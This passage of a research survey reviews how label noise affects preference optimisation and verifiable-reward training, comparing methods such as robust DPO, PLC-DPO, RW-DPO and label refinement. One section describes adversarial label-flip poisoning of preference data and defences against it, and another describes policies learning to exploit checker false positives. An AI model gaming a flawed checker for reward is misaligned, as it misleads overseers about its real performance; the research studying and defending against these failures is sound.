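The experiments used DPO at noise rates of up to 50%, and the gold model judged how often the trained policy beat the model it started from. Below 30% noise, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still won more than half of its comparisons at 45% noise, as the theory predicts, but at 50%, where the labels were random, it ended up slightly worse than before training.

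All three types of noise did about the same harm at the same noise rate. This is surprising, because stochastic noise mostly reverses pairs in which the two responses are almost equally good. There may be a difference that win rate does not capture, since it measures how often a policy wins but not by how much.

The settings in this experiment also show that such noise rates are ordinary. With γ at 1, stochastic noise is the same logistic model of human choice that DPO assumes. The γ values that Gao and colleagues needed to reach each noise rate imply that an annotator who followed this model exactly would contradict the gold model on just over 20% of the summary pairs and almost 30% of the dialogue pairs. Both responses in a pair came from the same model, so many pairs were close in quality.

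Stronger regularisation did not reduce the harm. A stronger KL penalty sometimes lowered the win rate further, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) lowered it significantly. Filtering helped with some types of noise. The filter kept a pair only if the gold model was confident about which response was better, regardless of the label. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, which requires a score gap of about 1.4, it discarded more than half the data but still improved the policy at every rate of stochastic and Gaussian noise. It did not help with random flips, because these are as common among clear-cut pairs as among close ones. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made the results worse.

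Developers could not copy this filter directly, because it uses the confidence of the gold model, which defines the correct labels. Anyone with such a model could correct every label instead of discarding pairs. The experiment shows that dropping close pairs helps when errors are concentrated among them, but not how well this works with a less accurate measure of closeness. The gold model also judged the final policies, so a policy that learned to exploit that model's quirks would count as an improvement.

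Im and Li ran their tests on short statements with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, at flip rates from 0% to 50% in five-point steps, and averaged ten runs per setting. The model tolerated flips better when trained on "willingness to make acausal trades", where the embeddings were well separated, than on "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were less well separated. An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated the statements more widely and tolerated flips better. The test measured only whether the model ranked two one-token answers correctly, which is much easier than writing a good response.

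### From down-weighting pairs to reversing them

The correction in robust DPO treats every pair alike. A different approach is to reduce the influence of pairs whose labels the policy contradicts. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, began by showing the problem on film reviews with GPT-2-large, a model of under a billion parameters. With 10% or 30% of pairs flipped, DPO moved away from the reference model more slowly and earned less reward in the same training time. With 40% flipped, loosening the KL penalty did not restore the lost reward. Their method, Dr. DPO, minimises

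L = −β′ · log( average of σ(u)^(1/β′) )

where u is the implicit reward of the response labelled better minus that of the other. The gradient for each pair is the ordinary DPO gradient multiplied by σ(u)^(1/β′), up to a common factor, so a pair counts for less when the policy disagrees with its label. With β′ at 1, the method weights pairs in the same way as the symmetric sigmoid loss.

ROPO, from the same period, combines a noise-tolerant loss with repeated filtering. Both methods can reduce a flipped pair's influence, but neither uses the fact that the opposite label would be right. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) does use it, by treating each label as possibly clean, flipped or tied. The method standardises u using its running mean and spread, then converts the result into three weights that sum to one. A high value favours "clean", a low one "flipped", and one near zero "tied". The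 loss combines ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a term that pulls the two implicit rewards together. Training starts with plain DPO because the margins carry little information at first, and later corrects most strongly where one of the three weights dominates.

Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO on flipped pairs by training Qwen2.5-1.5B for one epoch on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by AI, with 5% to 30% of the pairs flipped. They then used a reward model to compare each policy with one trained by DPO on the unflipped data. PLC-DPO won 66.9% of comparisons at 5% flips and 61.9% at 30%. At the same two levels, ROPO won 55.6% and 56.9%, while Dr. DPO fell from 51.3% to 33.8%. These figures come from single runs on 80 prompts, so each has a margin of error of about ten points. PLC-DPO also won 66.9% when trained on data with no injected flips, so its lead over DPO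 on these prompts cannot come only from correcting injected errors.

The size of the lead also depends on the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B trained without injected flips, PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO was 76.9% with the reward model as judge and 61.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same prompts. ROPO's win rate dropped from 71.9% to 55.0%. The ranking was the same under both judges.

### Does the correction find the flips?

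A further method, RW-DPO, makes it possible to check where the corrections land. It gives each pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1, and models the probability of the observed label as

w·p + (1 − w)·(1 − p)

where p is the policy's own probability that the label is right. At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At one half the expression no longer depends on the policy, so the pair has no effect, and at 0 the label is reversed. Training alternates between updating the policy and recalculating the weights. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 for every pair on which the policy agrees with the label or disagrees only mildly.

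*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* tested the method by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs, with three seeds. It flipped labels at random and gave both robust DPO and conservative DPO the true flip rate. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 prompts on which a reward model scored each policy's response higher than that of a policy trained by DPO on unflipped labels.

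| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Plain DPO's performance drops further with each increase in the share of flipped pairs, as it did in the T5 experiment. Robust DPO recovers some of the loss. Conservative DPO does worse than plain DPO, which fits the theoretical result that it counts the noise twice. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO show no decline with up to 30% of pairs flipped, and both beat DPO trained on unflipped labels.

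Neither RW-DPO nor PLC-DPO is very good at finding the flipped pairs. RW-DPO reduced the weight of about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11–13% of the others. When 30% of labels were flipped, about half of the pairs it down-weighted had flipped labels, and when 10% were flipped, only about a quarter did. PLC-DPO spread its correction so evenly that flipped pairs received no more of it than they would have by chance. Cho and colleagues had found better targeting in their own diagnostics. With 20% of labels corrupted, a flipped pair got a higher "flipped" weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time.

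Two methods that differ this much in accuracy but achieve the same win rate probably owe much of their success to something other than finding injected flips. They may correct errors already present in UltraFeedback, or they may stop the policy from becoming too confident, whether or not the labels are wrong. If they work by limiting confidence, they must do more than soften every label, because conservative DPO does that and did worse than plain DPO. Both methods ranked held-out pairs slightly less accurately than DPO, even though the judge preferred their responses. Reversal does seem to matter. When Cho and colleagues removed it from PLC-DPO, the average win rate on four benchmarks fell from 59.0% to 51.6%, on data with no injected flips.

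Errors in the original data also affect the actual noise rate after 30% of labels are flipped. If 20% of the labels were already wrong and the injected flips were independent of them, flipping 30% would correct some errors and create others, leaving 38% of the labels wrong. The policy trained on "clean" labels would have learned from data with 20% noise. Im and Li avoided a popular dialogue dataset for this reason, citing estimates that 25–30% of its labels are wrong. The T5 experiment does not have this problem, because its gold model defines the correct labels.

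### Flips with a pattern

Almost all of these experiments flip labels independently of the responses' content. Nishimori and colleagues point out that real annotators can err in one direction, for example by always favouring the output of a better-known model. A simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* suggests that such systematic errors do more harm than random ones. It used a simple linear model of preferences and measured the angle between the learned direction and the true one. With 10–40% of labels flipped at random, DPO's average angular error was 0.38. When the flips instead depended on a feature unrelated to quality, it was 0.59. With correct labels, the error was about 0.15 in both cases. RW-DPO, the most accurate method tested, reduced the 0.59 only to 0.57. A robust loss can do little here because systematic errors are hard to distinguish from real preferences.

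Someone who wants to manipulate a model can choose the most damaging flips. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study defences for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features. Let v be the difference between the features of the two responses and z the DPO margin. The gradient of the loss is −β·σ(−z)·v on a correctly labelled pair and β·σ(z)·v on the flipped pair. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, a flip always shifts the gradient by βv, whatever the policy has learned. A defender can therefore calculate before training which pairs would do the most damage if flipped, without knowing which labels are wrong.

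Their main defence removes the K pairs with the largest potential effect, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. A softer version gives those pairs less weight instead. They trained on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured damage as the KL divergence from a policy trained on the unflipped data, so lower is better.

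When the attack flipped the pairs with the largest potential effect, the divergence was 0.155 for plain DPO, 0.064 for the softer defence and 0.018 for removal. This is the best case for the defence, because the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that the defender removed. Against an attack designed to steer the policy towards a chosen target, removal combined with an extra penalty on parameter changes gave 0.118, and the penalty alone gave 0.130. Yang and colleagues also found that when fewer pairs were flipped, the defence could do more harm than the attack, because it discards good data. The main policy was a linear layer on top of fixed sentence embeddings, so these results give little indication of how an attack would change a language model's text.

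### Using comparisons to repair the training data

All the methods so far use comparisons to train the policy. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) ask whether unreliable comparisons would be better used to correct the example answers that a model imitates before preference training. They used a small model to supervise a larger one. The small model wrote the example answers, and a second copy of it, trained as a judge, compared responses. Such a supervisor's errors reflect its misunderstandings, so they resemble real mistakes more than random flips do.

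The experiments used Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 2B model supervised the 7B model, and the 7B model supervised the 70B model. The 2B model also supervised the 70B model on writing database queries, and it supervised the 7B model on following instructions safely. In all four settings, DPO on the smaller model's comparisons added little or nothing to what the larger model had learned from the examples, and sometimes made the larger model worse.

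Each round of their alternative, iterative label refinement, has five steps:

1. Split the example answers into two halves and train a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it has not seen, so that it cannot repeat answers it has memorised.
3. Ask the small judge to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer where the judge prefers the new one, changing at most 15% of the dataset and starting with the most confident choices.
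5. Train a new model from scratch on the revised examples.

Refinement beat DPO in all four settings, although the improvements were modest. Over six rounds, both methods' GSM8K accuracy stayed between roughly 35% and 39% for the 7B model and between 66% and 72% for the 70B model. Replacing answers without using the judge's comparisons made the models worse. The judge is a separate model, unlike in self-rewarding methods, where the policy judges its own responses.

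A wrong comparison does limited damage in this procedure because it replaces only one example with a worse one, and a later round can reverse the swap. Suppose the new answer is better for 30 prompts and worse for 20, and the judge is right 60% of the time. The judge will then accept 18 better answers and 8 worse ones. If the new answer were better for only 20 prompts and worse for 30, the same judge would accept 12 of each. The method therefore needs new answers that are better often enough, as well as a judge that is more accurate than chance.

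DPO's accuracy depended on which comparisons it was trained on. With the 2B model supervising the 7B model, Ye and colleagues measured 32% accuracy after one round of DPO on all comparisons and 36% after one round on the most confident 15%. They used the filtered version in their main results, so the judge's least confident choices do not fully explain why refinement outperformed DPO.

The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. When the comparisons were always right, a weaker penalty gave better results. With the small model's comparisons, a weak penalty lowered accuracy, and only a strong one allowed any improvement, which was small because the policy could barely change. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from a stronger penalty in their T5 experiments. The kind of error may explain the difference. Random flips leave the average update pointing in the right direction,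 so a stronger penalty mostly slows progress. A small model's mistakes can make the average update wrong for some types of problem, and a stronger penalty then limits the damage.

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with human workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers and about 30 seconds to a minute for each preference comparison. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described an unmapped wood. Another later replaced this with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method. With Llama 3 70B, refinement improved in both rounds. DPO improved slowly under a strong penalty, while under a weak one it rose quickly and then levelled off.

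The human study's results resembled those of the simulations with poor examples but reliable comparisons, probably because people can judge a simple answer faster than they can write one. The study is therefore better evidence for repairing bad examples than for coping with bad comparisons. In the simulations where both the examples and the comparisons were reliable, DPO worked well and refinement was unnecessary.

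## Experiments with injected reward errors

Researchers inject errors in RLVR by flipping the checker's verdicts or putting wrong answers in the answer key. They train a policy on the corrupted rewards, then test it with an accurate checker. Plesner and colleagues reached a very different conclusion from Zhu and Kang about how much harm the errors do, although both groups trained Qwen models of similar size.

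### Flipping the rewards for whole questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with PPO, which compares each response's reward with a second network's prediction instead of with the rewards of a group of responses. The model wrote four responses per question, and the researchers flipped all four rewards for a randomly chosen share of questions. Accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, started at about 5% and peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and at 72.02% with rewards flipped for 40% of questions. Training collapsed at 50%, where the reward carries no information.

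Most of the 70-point gain did not depend on correct rewards. In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the policy for using any of 40 common reasoning phrases, such as "First I need to". Its score peaked at 70.21%, then declined as its reasoning grew too long to finish. Checking the answers therefore added only about 5.6 points in this set-up, and flipping the rewards for 40% of questions removed 3.8 of those points, or about two-thirds. This proportion is rough because it compares peak scores, but the noise looks much more harmful by this measure than when the loss is compared with the full 70-point gain.

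Plesner and colleagues ran more repeats, training Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset. The reward was the share of unit tests that a program passed, and they flipped the results for whole groups of responses. They averaged the scores from two fixed evaluations late in training to avoid picking each run's best score.

| Groups flipped | Runs | Late score | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
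|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The average loss stays within one point at flip rates up to 20%, but the intervals include losses of about three points. The intervals also cover only the variation between seeds. With only 90 validation problems, a different set might give different results. At a 50% flip rate, the four runs ended so far apart that the interval extends beyond any possible score.

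A response with no code block always received −0.25, even in a flipped group, so this part of the reward stayed accurate throughout. The untrained model scored 0.487, and many of its early responses hit the length limit before finishing. Some of the improvement under noise may therefore come from learning to finish an answer. Lv and colleagues' model similarly improved with a phrase reward that did not check whether answers were correct.

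Plesner and colleagues also tried graduate-level science questions, with a related algorithm and one run per setting. The best score was 60.0% with clean rewards and 60.3% with 30% of rewards flipped. This is weak evidence that training tolerates reward errors, because even clean rewards raised the score only six points from 54.0% before training, a gain of about 12 of the 198 test questions.

### Wrong answers in the key

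*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on an answer key made of the model's own wrong answers. On MATH-500, the trained model scored within five points of one trained on clean labels, which suggested that correct labels hardly mattered. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of the supposedly wrong labels and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. Their fuller check removed 16.4% of the labels.

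When trained only on wrong labels, the policy scored 9.0 points below clean training on MATH-500, 8.5 below on the AMC competition problems and 10.0 below on the harder AIME problems. The AIME gap amounts to six answers, since the test had only 60 problems. A policy rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box did as well or better, so the model learned nothing useful from the wrong labels beyond the format. When Zhu and Kang mixed right and wrong labels, the average drop in score grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%.

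The correct labels hidden in the earlier dataset probably explain only part of its good result. If the loss grows roughly linearly between those two figures, correcting 16.4% of the labels should recover about 1.5 points, but the gap between the two studies on MATH-500 is about four points.

Zhu and Kang attribute the damage to the confirmation bias loop, which the coat problem illustrates. A policy that answers £52 five times in eight earns an average reward of 0.625 if the answer key wrongly lists £52, but 0.375 if it lists the correct answer, £54. With the wrong key, GRPO makes £52 more likely, so the next group contains more of it and earns more reward. Eventually all eight responses are £52. Their rewards are then equal, so the group produces no gradient and further training on this problem cannot bring £54 back.

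The training records fit this account. Compared with training on clean labels, the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was 9% lower on average, and its responses to AIME problems averaged 932 tokens instead of 1,343. Zhu and Kang take the shorter responses as a sign of weaker reasoning, which is plausible because a familiar wrong answer may need fewer steps. But short responses are not harmful in themselves. Plesner and colleagues saw responses shorten during training both with clean rewards and with 10% of rewards flipped.

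The damage from a wrong label depends on whether the policy ever gives that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label active if the policy can produce it and inactive if it cannot. In the coat example, £52 is active and £417 is inactive. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, with wrong labels that were either strings the model was unlikely to write or wrong answers it had just given. The table shows the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, where the model scored 24.8 before this training.

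| Wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Inactive labels mostly waste the problems they are attached to. The score barely changed as the share of inactive labels rose from 50% to 90%, so 80 correctly labelled problems were about as useful as 400. Active labels can push the policy below its starting point, but only when they far outnumber correct ones. On tests outside mathematics, active labels did damage at a lower share of wrong labels. With half the labels wrong, the average score on those tests was 49.1 with active labels and 57.2 with inactive ones.

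Inactive labels can still do harm. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as answers, the policy finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. Most of these labels would match no response and produce no update. If one response in a group of 16 matches by luck, its advantage is +3.87, so these rare updates are large and reinforce lucky guesses, which may be why the model collapsed.

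### How far the results conflict

The two papers report similar losses but interpret them differently. On MATH-500, Zhu and Kang's policies scored just over three points below clean training when half the labels were wrong, and Lv and colleagues' policy scored 3.8 points below clean training with 40% of rewards flipped. Lv and colleagues considered this gap small compared with the total improvement from a starting score of 5%, and concluded that training is robust. Zhu and Kang measured the damage by the gap itself, which is more useful for anyone deciding whether to pay for better labels.

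The meaning of a noise rate depends on how the errors are injected. Flipping a question's rewards penalises every right response and rewards every wrong one. A wrong answer in the key also withholds reward from right responses, but it rewards only the wrong responses that match it. Flipping the rewards for every question would invert the whole signal, whereas a completely wrong answer key lowered performance by 8.5 to 10 points. The wrong answers to different problems probably have little in common, so learning them has less effect on how the policy reasons about other problems. Right answers share sound methods, which may explain why a minority of correct labels can outweigh a majority of wrong ones.

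Besides the kind of error, Gupta and Joshi point to the training budget and the algorithm's settings. The experiments also differ in what happens when a problem is repeated.

Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips each time a problem appeared. Their policy trained on each problem about 33 times, so the flips largely averaged out. At a 20% flip rate, fewer than one problem in 10,000 would have wrong rewards on most of its appearances. At 40%, about 12% would, and the score also fell sharply at that rate. A wrong answer key, however, repeats the same error every time the problem appears. Zhu and Kang's policy went through its data three times, at about 200 steps a pass, and with wrong labels alone its accuracy peaked near step 200 and then declined. A study that stopped after one pass would have reported a smaller loss of accuracy. Lv and colleagues' published curves stop at 150 steps,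 when the policy had trained on at most about a third of the 57,000 questions.

The effect of reward errors also depends on whether they affect a whole group of responses or a single response. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping single responses only slows convergence and hardly counts as noise. Plesner and colleagues found that, at a 10% flip rate, flipping single responses did more harm than flipping whole groups. A second model, GLM4 9B, peaked at 0.905 with clean rewards, 0.900 with whole groups flipped and 0.866 with single responses flipped. For Qwen3 8B, flipping the result of one unit test for the whole group gave a peak of 0.893, while flipping each response's test results separately gave 0.854. Most of these figures come from one or two runs, but they agree in direction. The two studies may disagree because they used different algorithms, since GRPO normalises rewards within a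 group and PPO does not.

Identical error rates can have different effects. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the rewards in half of all groups, the policy's peak score averaged 0.599. The peak was 0.781, though with a single seed, when the errors came from two independent group-wide faults, each with a probability of one half. In the second setup, only a quarter of groups have reversed advantages, and half produce no update.

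### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

A policy cannot learn to trigger random flips, and learning a wrong answer in one problem's key helps little on the next. Egashira and colleagues studied false positives that work across many problems because they depend on a feature of the response. Gupta and Joshi summarise their results on arithmetic tasks, where random errors mostly delayed learning, although one OLMo model also finished lower when the checker rejected half of its right answers. The effects of feature-dependent false positives ranged from no visible harm to total failure. Clean training reached a pass@1 of 85.6%. With one such false positive, pass@1 fell to 0.6%, and with another it plateaued at 64.3%.

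The size of the drop followed the product of how often the policy produces the feature before training and how large an advantage the feature brings when it appears. If a feature occurs in one response in 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain it, so training rarely reinforces it. If the feature is common but the checker accepts it only half the time, a policy that already answers most problems correctly gets more reward by solving them. Egashira and colleagues found that the policy did not exploit a false positive of this kind. The checker's error rate alone is not enough to predict the result, because the same rate can come from a feature worth exploiting or from one that is not.

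Systematic false negatives did less damage. They produced a plateau when they covered a whole type of problem, and policies could sometimes avoid them by changing how they wrote their answers.

Occasional access to an accurate checker helped, but it was expensive. With a checker on every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required one on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the feature, which still earned reward on the other steps.

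### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward is unrelated to the response. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to improve models from the Llama3 and OLMo2 families. The J analysis predicts no systematic change under random rewards, so the gain must have another cause.

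Shao and colleagues point to clipping as the explanation. If each response is equally likely to have a positive or a negative advantage, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average while its probability ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping removes only the upward push, and below 0.8 it removes only the downward push. Plesner and colleagues show algebraically that the average update then returns the ratio to this band.

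This treats common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit of 1.2 times that value, while a token with a probability of 0.05 reaches it at 0.06. Random rewards therefore hold back rare tokens whose probability has started to rise, but not common ones, and the policy's existing habits become stronger. Qwen2.5-Math models often reason by writing code that they never run. With spurious rewards, the share of responses that did so rose from 65% to over 90%. If that habit produces better answers than the alternatives, accuracy rises as well.

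A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) compared correct rewards with random rewards, inverted rewards and rewards for matching the model's most common wrong answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark free of contamination. Random rewards may therefore have helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised.

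*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers. It selects questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and treats them as leaked. A real improvement in reasoning would also turn wrong answers into right ones, so the selection assumes part of what the study sets out to show.

In a third account, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal and that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. Whether this helps depends on how strong the model already is. If a policy answers a problem correctly 60% of the time, concentrating on its most common answer raises its accuracy. For the coat problem, where the most common answer, £52, is wrong, the same change would lower it. The study found gains in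 models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen's training data cannot explain. Its experiments also used training data presumed to be new to Qwen2.5-Math, but this does not show that the test problems were new to the model.

Random rewards brought little improvement on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. This fits the contamination account, but it also fits the third account, because the problems are hard and a policy's most common answer is more often wrong. The explanations could all be partly right, but they do not cover every case. Flipping rewards at a rate of 50% caused Qwen2.5-7B to collapse in Lv and colleagues' experiments, and in Plesner and colleagues' experiments it left Qwen3 8B more than 50 points below clean training on average.

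In the other experiments too, a policy that scores well on MATH-500 after noisy training may have learned little from the reward, so the noisy run needs to beat a random-reward or format-reward run as well as the untrained model. Zhu and Kang's results are safer because they included a format reward and two of their five benchmarks were newer than the model.

### Correcting for known error rates

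If a checker makes errors at the same rates on every question, simple algebra can remove their average effect. A wrong response then earns an average reward equal to the false-positive rate FP, and a right response earns FP + J. The backward correction inverts this relation by replacing each reward r with

(r − FP) / J

which averages 0 for wrong responses and 1 for right ones. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7, so rewards of 1 and 0 become 1.29 and −0.14.

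The correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, because subtracting one constant from every reward and dividing by another leaves the normalised advantages unchanged. Even outside GRPO, using one pair of rates for all questions multiplies the average gradient by 1/J, much like a higher learning rate. This can restore lost training speed, but it does not identify which rewards are wrong. It should help more when training includes a KL penalty, because noise weakens the effect of the reward but not that of the penalty. The correction also increases variance, since at a J of 0.2 it multiplies every random fluctuation by five.

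The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate FN. One choice of weights gives each rewarded response a weight of FN and each rejected response −(1 − FN). A right response then has an average weight of

(1 − FN)·FN − FN·(1 − FN) = 0

and a wrong one has

FP·FN − (1 − FP)(1 − FN) = −J

On average, training penalises incorrect responses and has no direct effect on correct ones, so correct responses become more likely. When the checker rejects many correct responses, each rejection gets less weight. At a false negative rate of 0.6, for example, a rejected response has a weight of −0.4.

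In experiments summarised by Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues tested both corrections. Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected responses to a small verifier model. When the injected false negatives depended on the answer's format, training with the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 for uncorrected training. With real checkers, the improvement was 1.2 to 2.8 points. Uncorrected noise also damaged abilities that the training did not target. The score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of school science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

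Noise-corrected GRPO, by El Mansouri and colleagues, estimates the error rates on a small set of correctly labelled examples and adjusts the gradient so that its average matches the gradient without reward errors. It improved mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points when reward models supplied the rewards. The same study reported the losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random flips under a KL penalty, so the method had larger losses to correct than in most studies.

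Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction, even with the true noise rate, brought no consistent improvement on mathematics problems when half the labels were wrong, because the label errors depend on the question. The checker makes no errors on a question with a correct key, but rejects every correct response to a question with a wrong one. Averaged over both kinds of question, the false-negative rate (FN) is about 0.5, so the weights are +0.5 for a rewarded response and −0.5 for a rejected one. If the key for the coat problem is £52, these weights make £52 more likely and the correct answer, £54, less likely, just as uncorrected training does.

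No formula that depends only on the reward and an average error rate can solve this, because a reward of 1 marks a right response on one question and a wrong response on another, and the formula gives the same result for both. A separate error rate for each question would work, but anyone who knew those rates would know which labels were wrong and could fix or remove them.

Zhu and Kang also tested four other variants of GRPO, which change its normalisation, choice of groups or clipping. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on all benchmarks. The test of clipping is weak because their settings allow only one update per batch. At that update, every probability ratio is still one, so clipping has no effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether clipping helps when each batch is used for several updates.

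### Correcting labels during training

Yang and colleagues propose Online Label Refinement, which changes the labels instead of the gradient. It relies on a pattern they observed when half the labels were wrong. Early in training, the policy's most frequent answer became more accurate on both mislabelled and correctly labelled problems. Updates from the correct labels improve solution methods that all the problems share, which initially outweighs the direct effect of the wrong labels. Later, accuracy on the mislabelled problems fell behind accuracy on the correctly labelled ones.

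Their theory gives a condition for the early improvement. If an update on a correctly labelled problem helps with a mislabelled problem half as much as a direct update would, and the advantages are equally large in both groups, the help outweighs the harm from the wrong labels as long as fewer than a third of the labels are wrong. The theory also assumes that the right answer starts out more likely than the wrong label.

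The method trains on the given labels for a few passes and records the most frequent answer to each problem, together with its share of the responses. It then replaces the label with the current most frequent answer if two conditions hold:

- The share has been rising, with a fitted slope above a threshold. A threshold of 0.05 per pass worked best in most settings.
- The answer is also the one that has been most frequent in the largest number of earlier passes.

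Suppose the answer key lists £417 for the coat problem, and £54 is the most frequent answer in five successive passes, given in 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 of the eight responses. The fitted slope of its share is 0.10 per pass, so the method changes the label to £54. It would have adopted £52 if that answer's share had grown in the same way.

With half the labels wrong, refinement raised the average mathematics score from 36.1 to 44.9 when the wrong labels were inactive and from 35.5 to 41.9 when they were active. With active wrong labels, over 90% of the answers it selected were right, and dropping either condition reduced that accuracy by about 20 points. Refinement still raised scores with 4,000 training problems, by 5.6 and 3.6 points respectively.

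Yang and colleagues also tried a standard technique from image classification, which keeps the examples with the smallest loss on the assumption that their labels are correct. Under active noise it cut the score to 18.1, below the untrained model's. In GRPO, a small loss often means that all the responses in a group received the same reward, so the technique selects problems that give the policy no training signal.

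Refinement depends on the policy finding the right answer before it converges on a wrong one. With 90% active noise, refinement raised the score only from 21.7 to 25.1, about the untrained model's score. Zhu and Kang's labels could be a harder test even at lower noise rates, because they are answers the model already tended to give before training. If such an answer is the most frequent one and its share is rising, it meets both of the method's conditions, and the method keeps the wrong label.

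## Errors in real datasets, reward models and judges

The estimated error rate of a real preference dataset depends on who checks the labels and by what standard, whereas in an injection experiment the researchers know which labels are wrong. For HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic, estimates range from about 15% to almost 40%.

### Human preference labels

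HH-RLHF has about 160,800 training pairs of chatbot responses. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro compare pairs with similar ones whose labels seemed to contradict them and decide which label was wrong. Gemini judged the label wrong in 14.9% of randomly chosen training pairs and 18.4% of randomly chosen test pairs. These verdicts can also be wrong. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the test-set audit, all three models gave the same verdict on only 48% of pairs. Of the 191 errors Gemini had confirmed among the suspicious test pairs, all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong.

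Other methods give higher figures. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels, and the model's predictions contradicted 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained model assigns low probability. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of Stanford Human Preferences, but only 6.1% of the AI-labelled UltraFeedback.

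Cleanlab's count for HH-RLHF covers 321,600 items, twice the number of pairs, so the program seems to have assessed each response separately. If so, the better of two poor responses would look like a bad response with the wrong label, which would inflate the error estimate. The low figure for UltraFeedback does not show that AI labels are more accurate, because a program that looks for inconsistency will miss the errors of a judge that always favours long answers.

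Some of the contradicted labels seem to be real mistakes. When *RLTHF* flipped them, the win rate of a DPO-trained policy against the model before DPO rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. Flipping probably corrected more labels than it corrupted, though it also made the labels more uniform and so easier to learn.

Yeh, Wang and colleagues re-annotated part of HH-RLHF to find out why its labels are unreliable (*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, 2024). Some labels were plain mistakes. In one conversation, a user who already liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the original annotator preferred a response about more board games to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. But where the new annotators disagreed with each other, the main reasons were subjective questions (28%), different criteria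 (29%) and different thresholds for the same criterion (37%).

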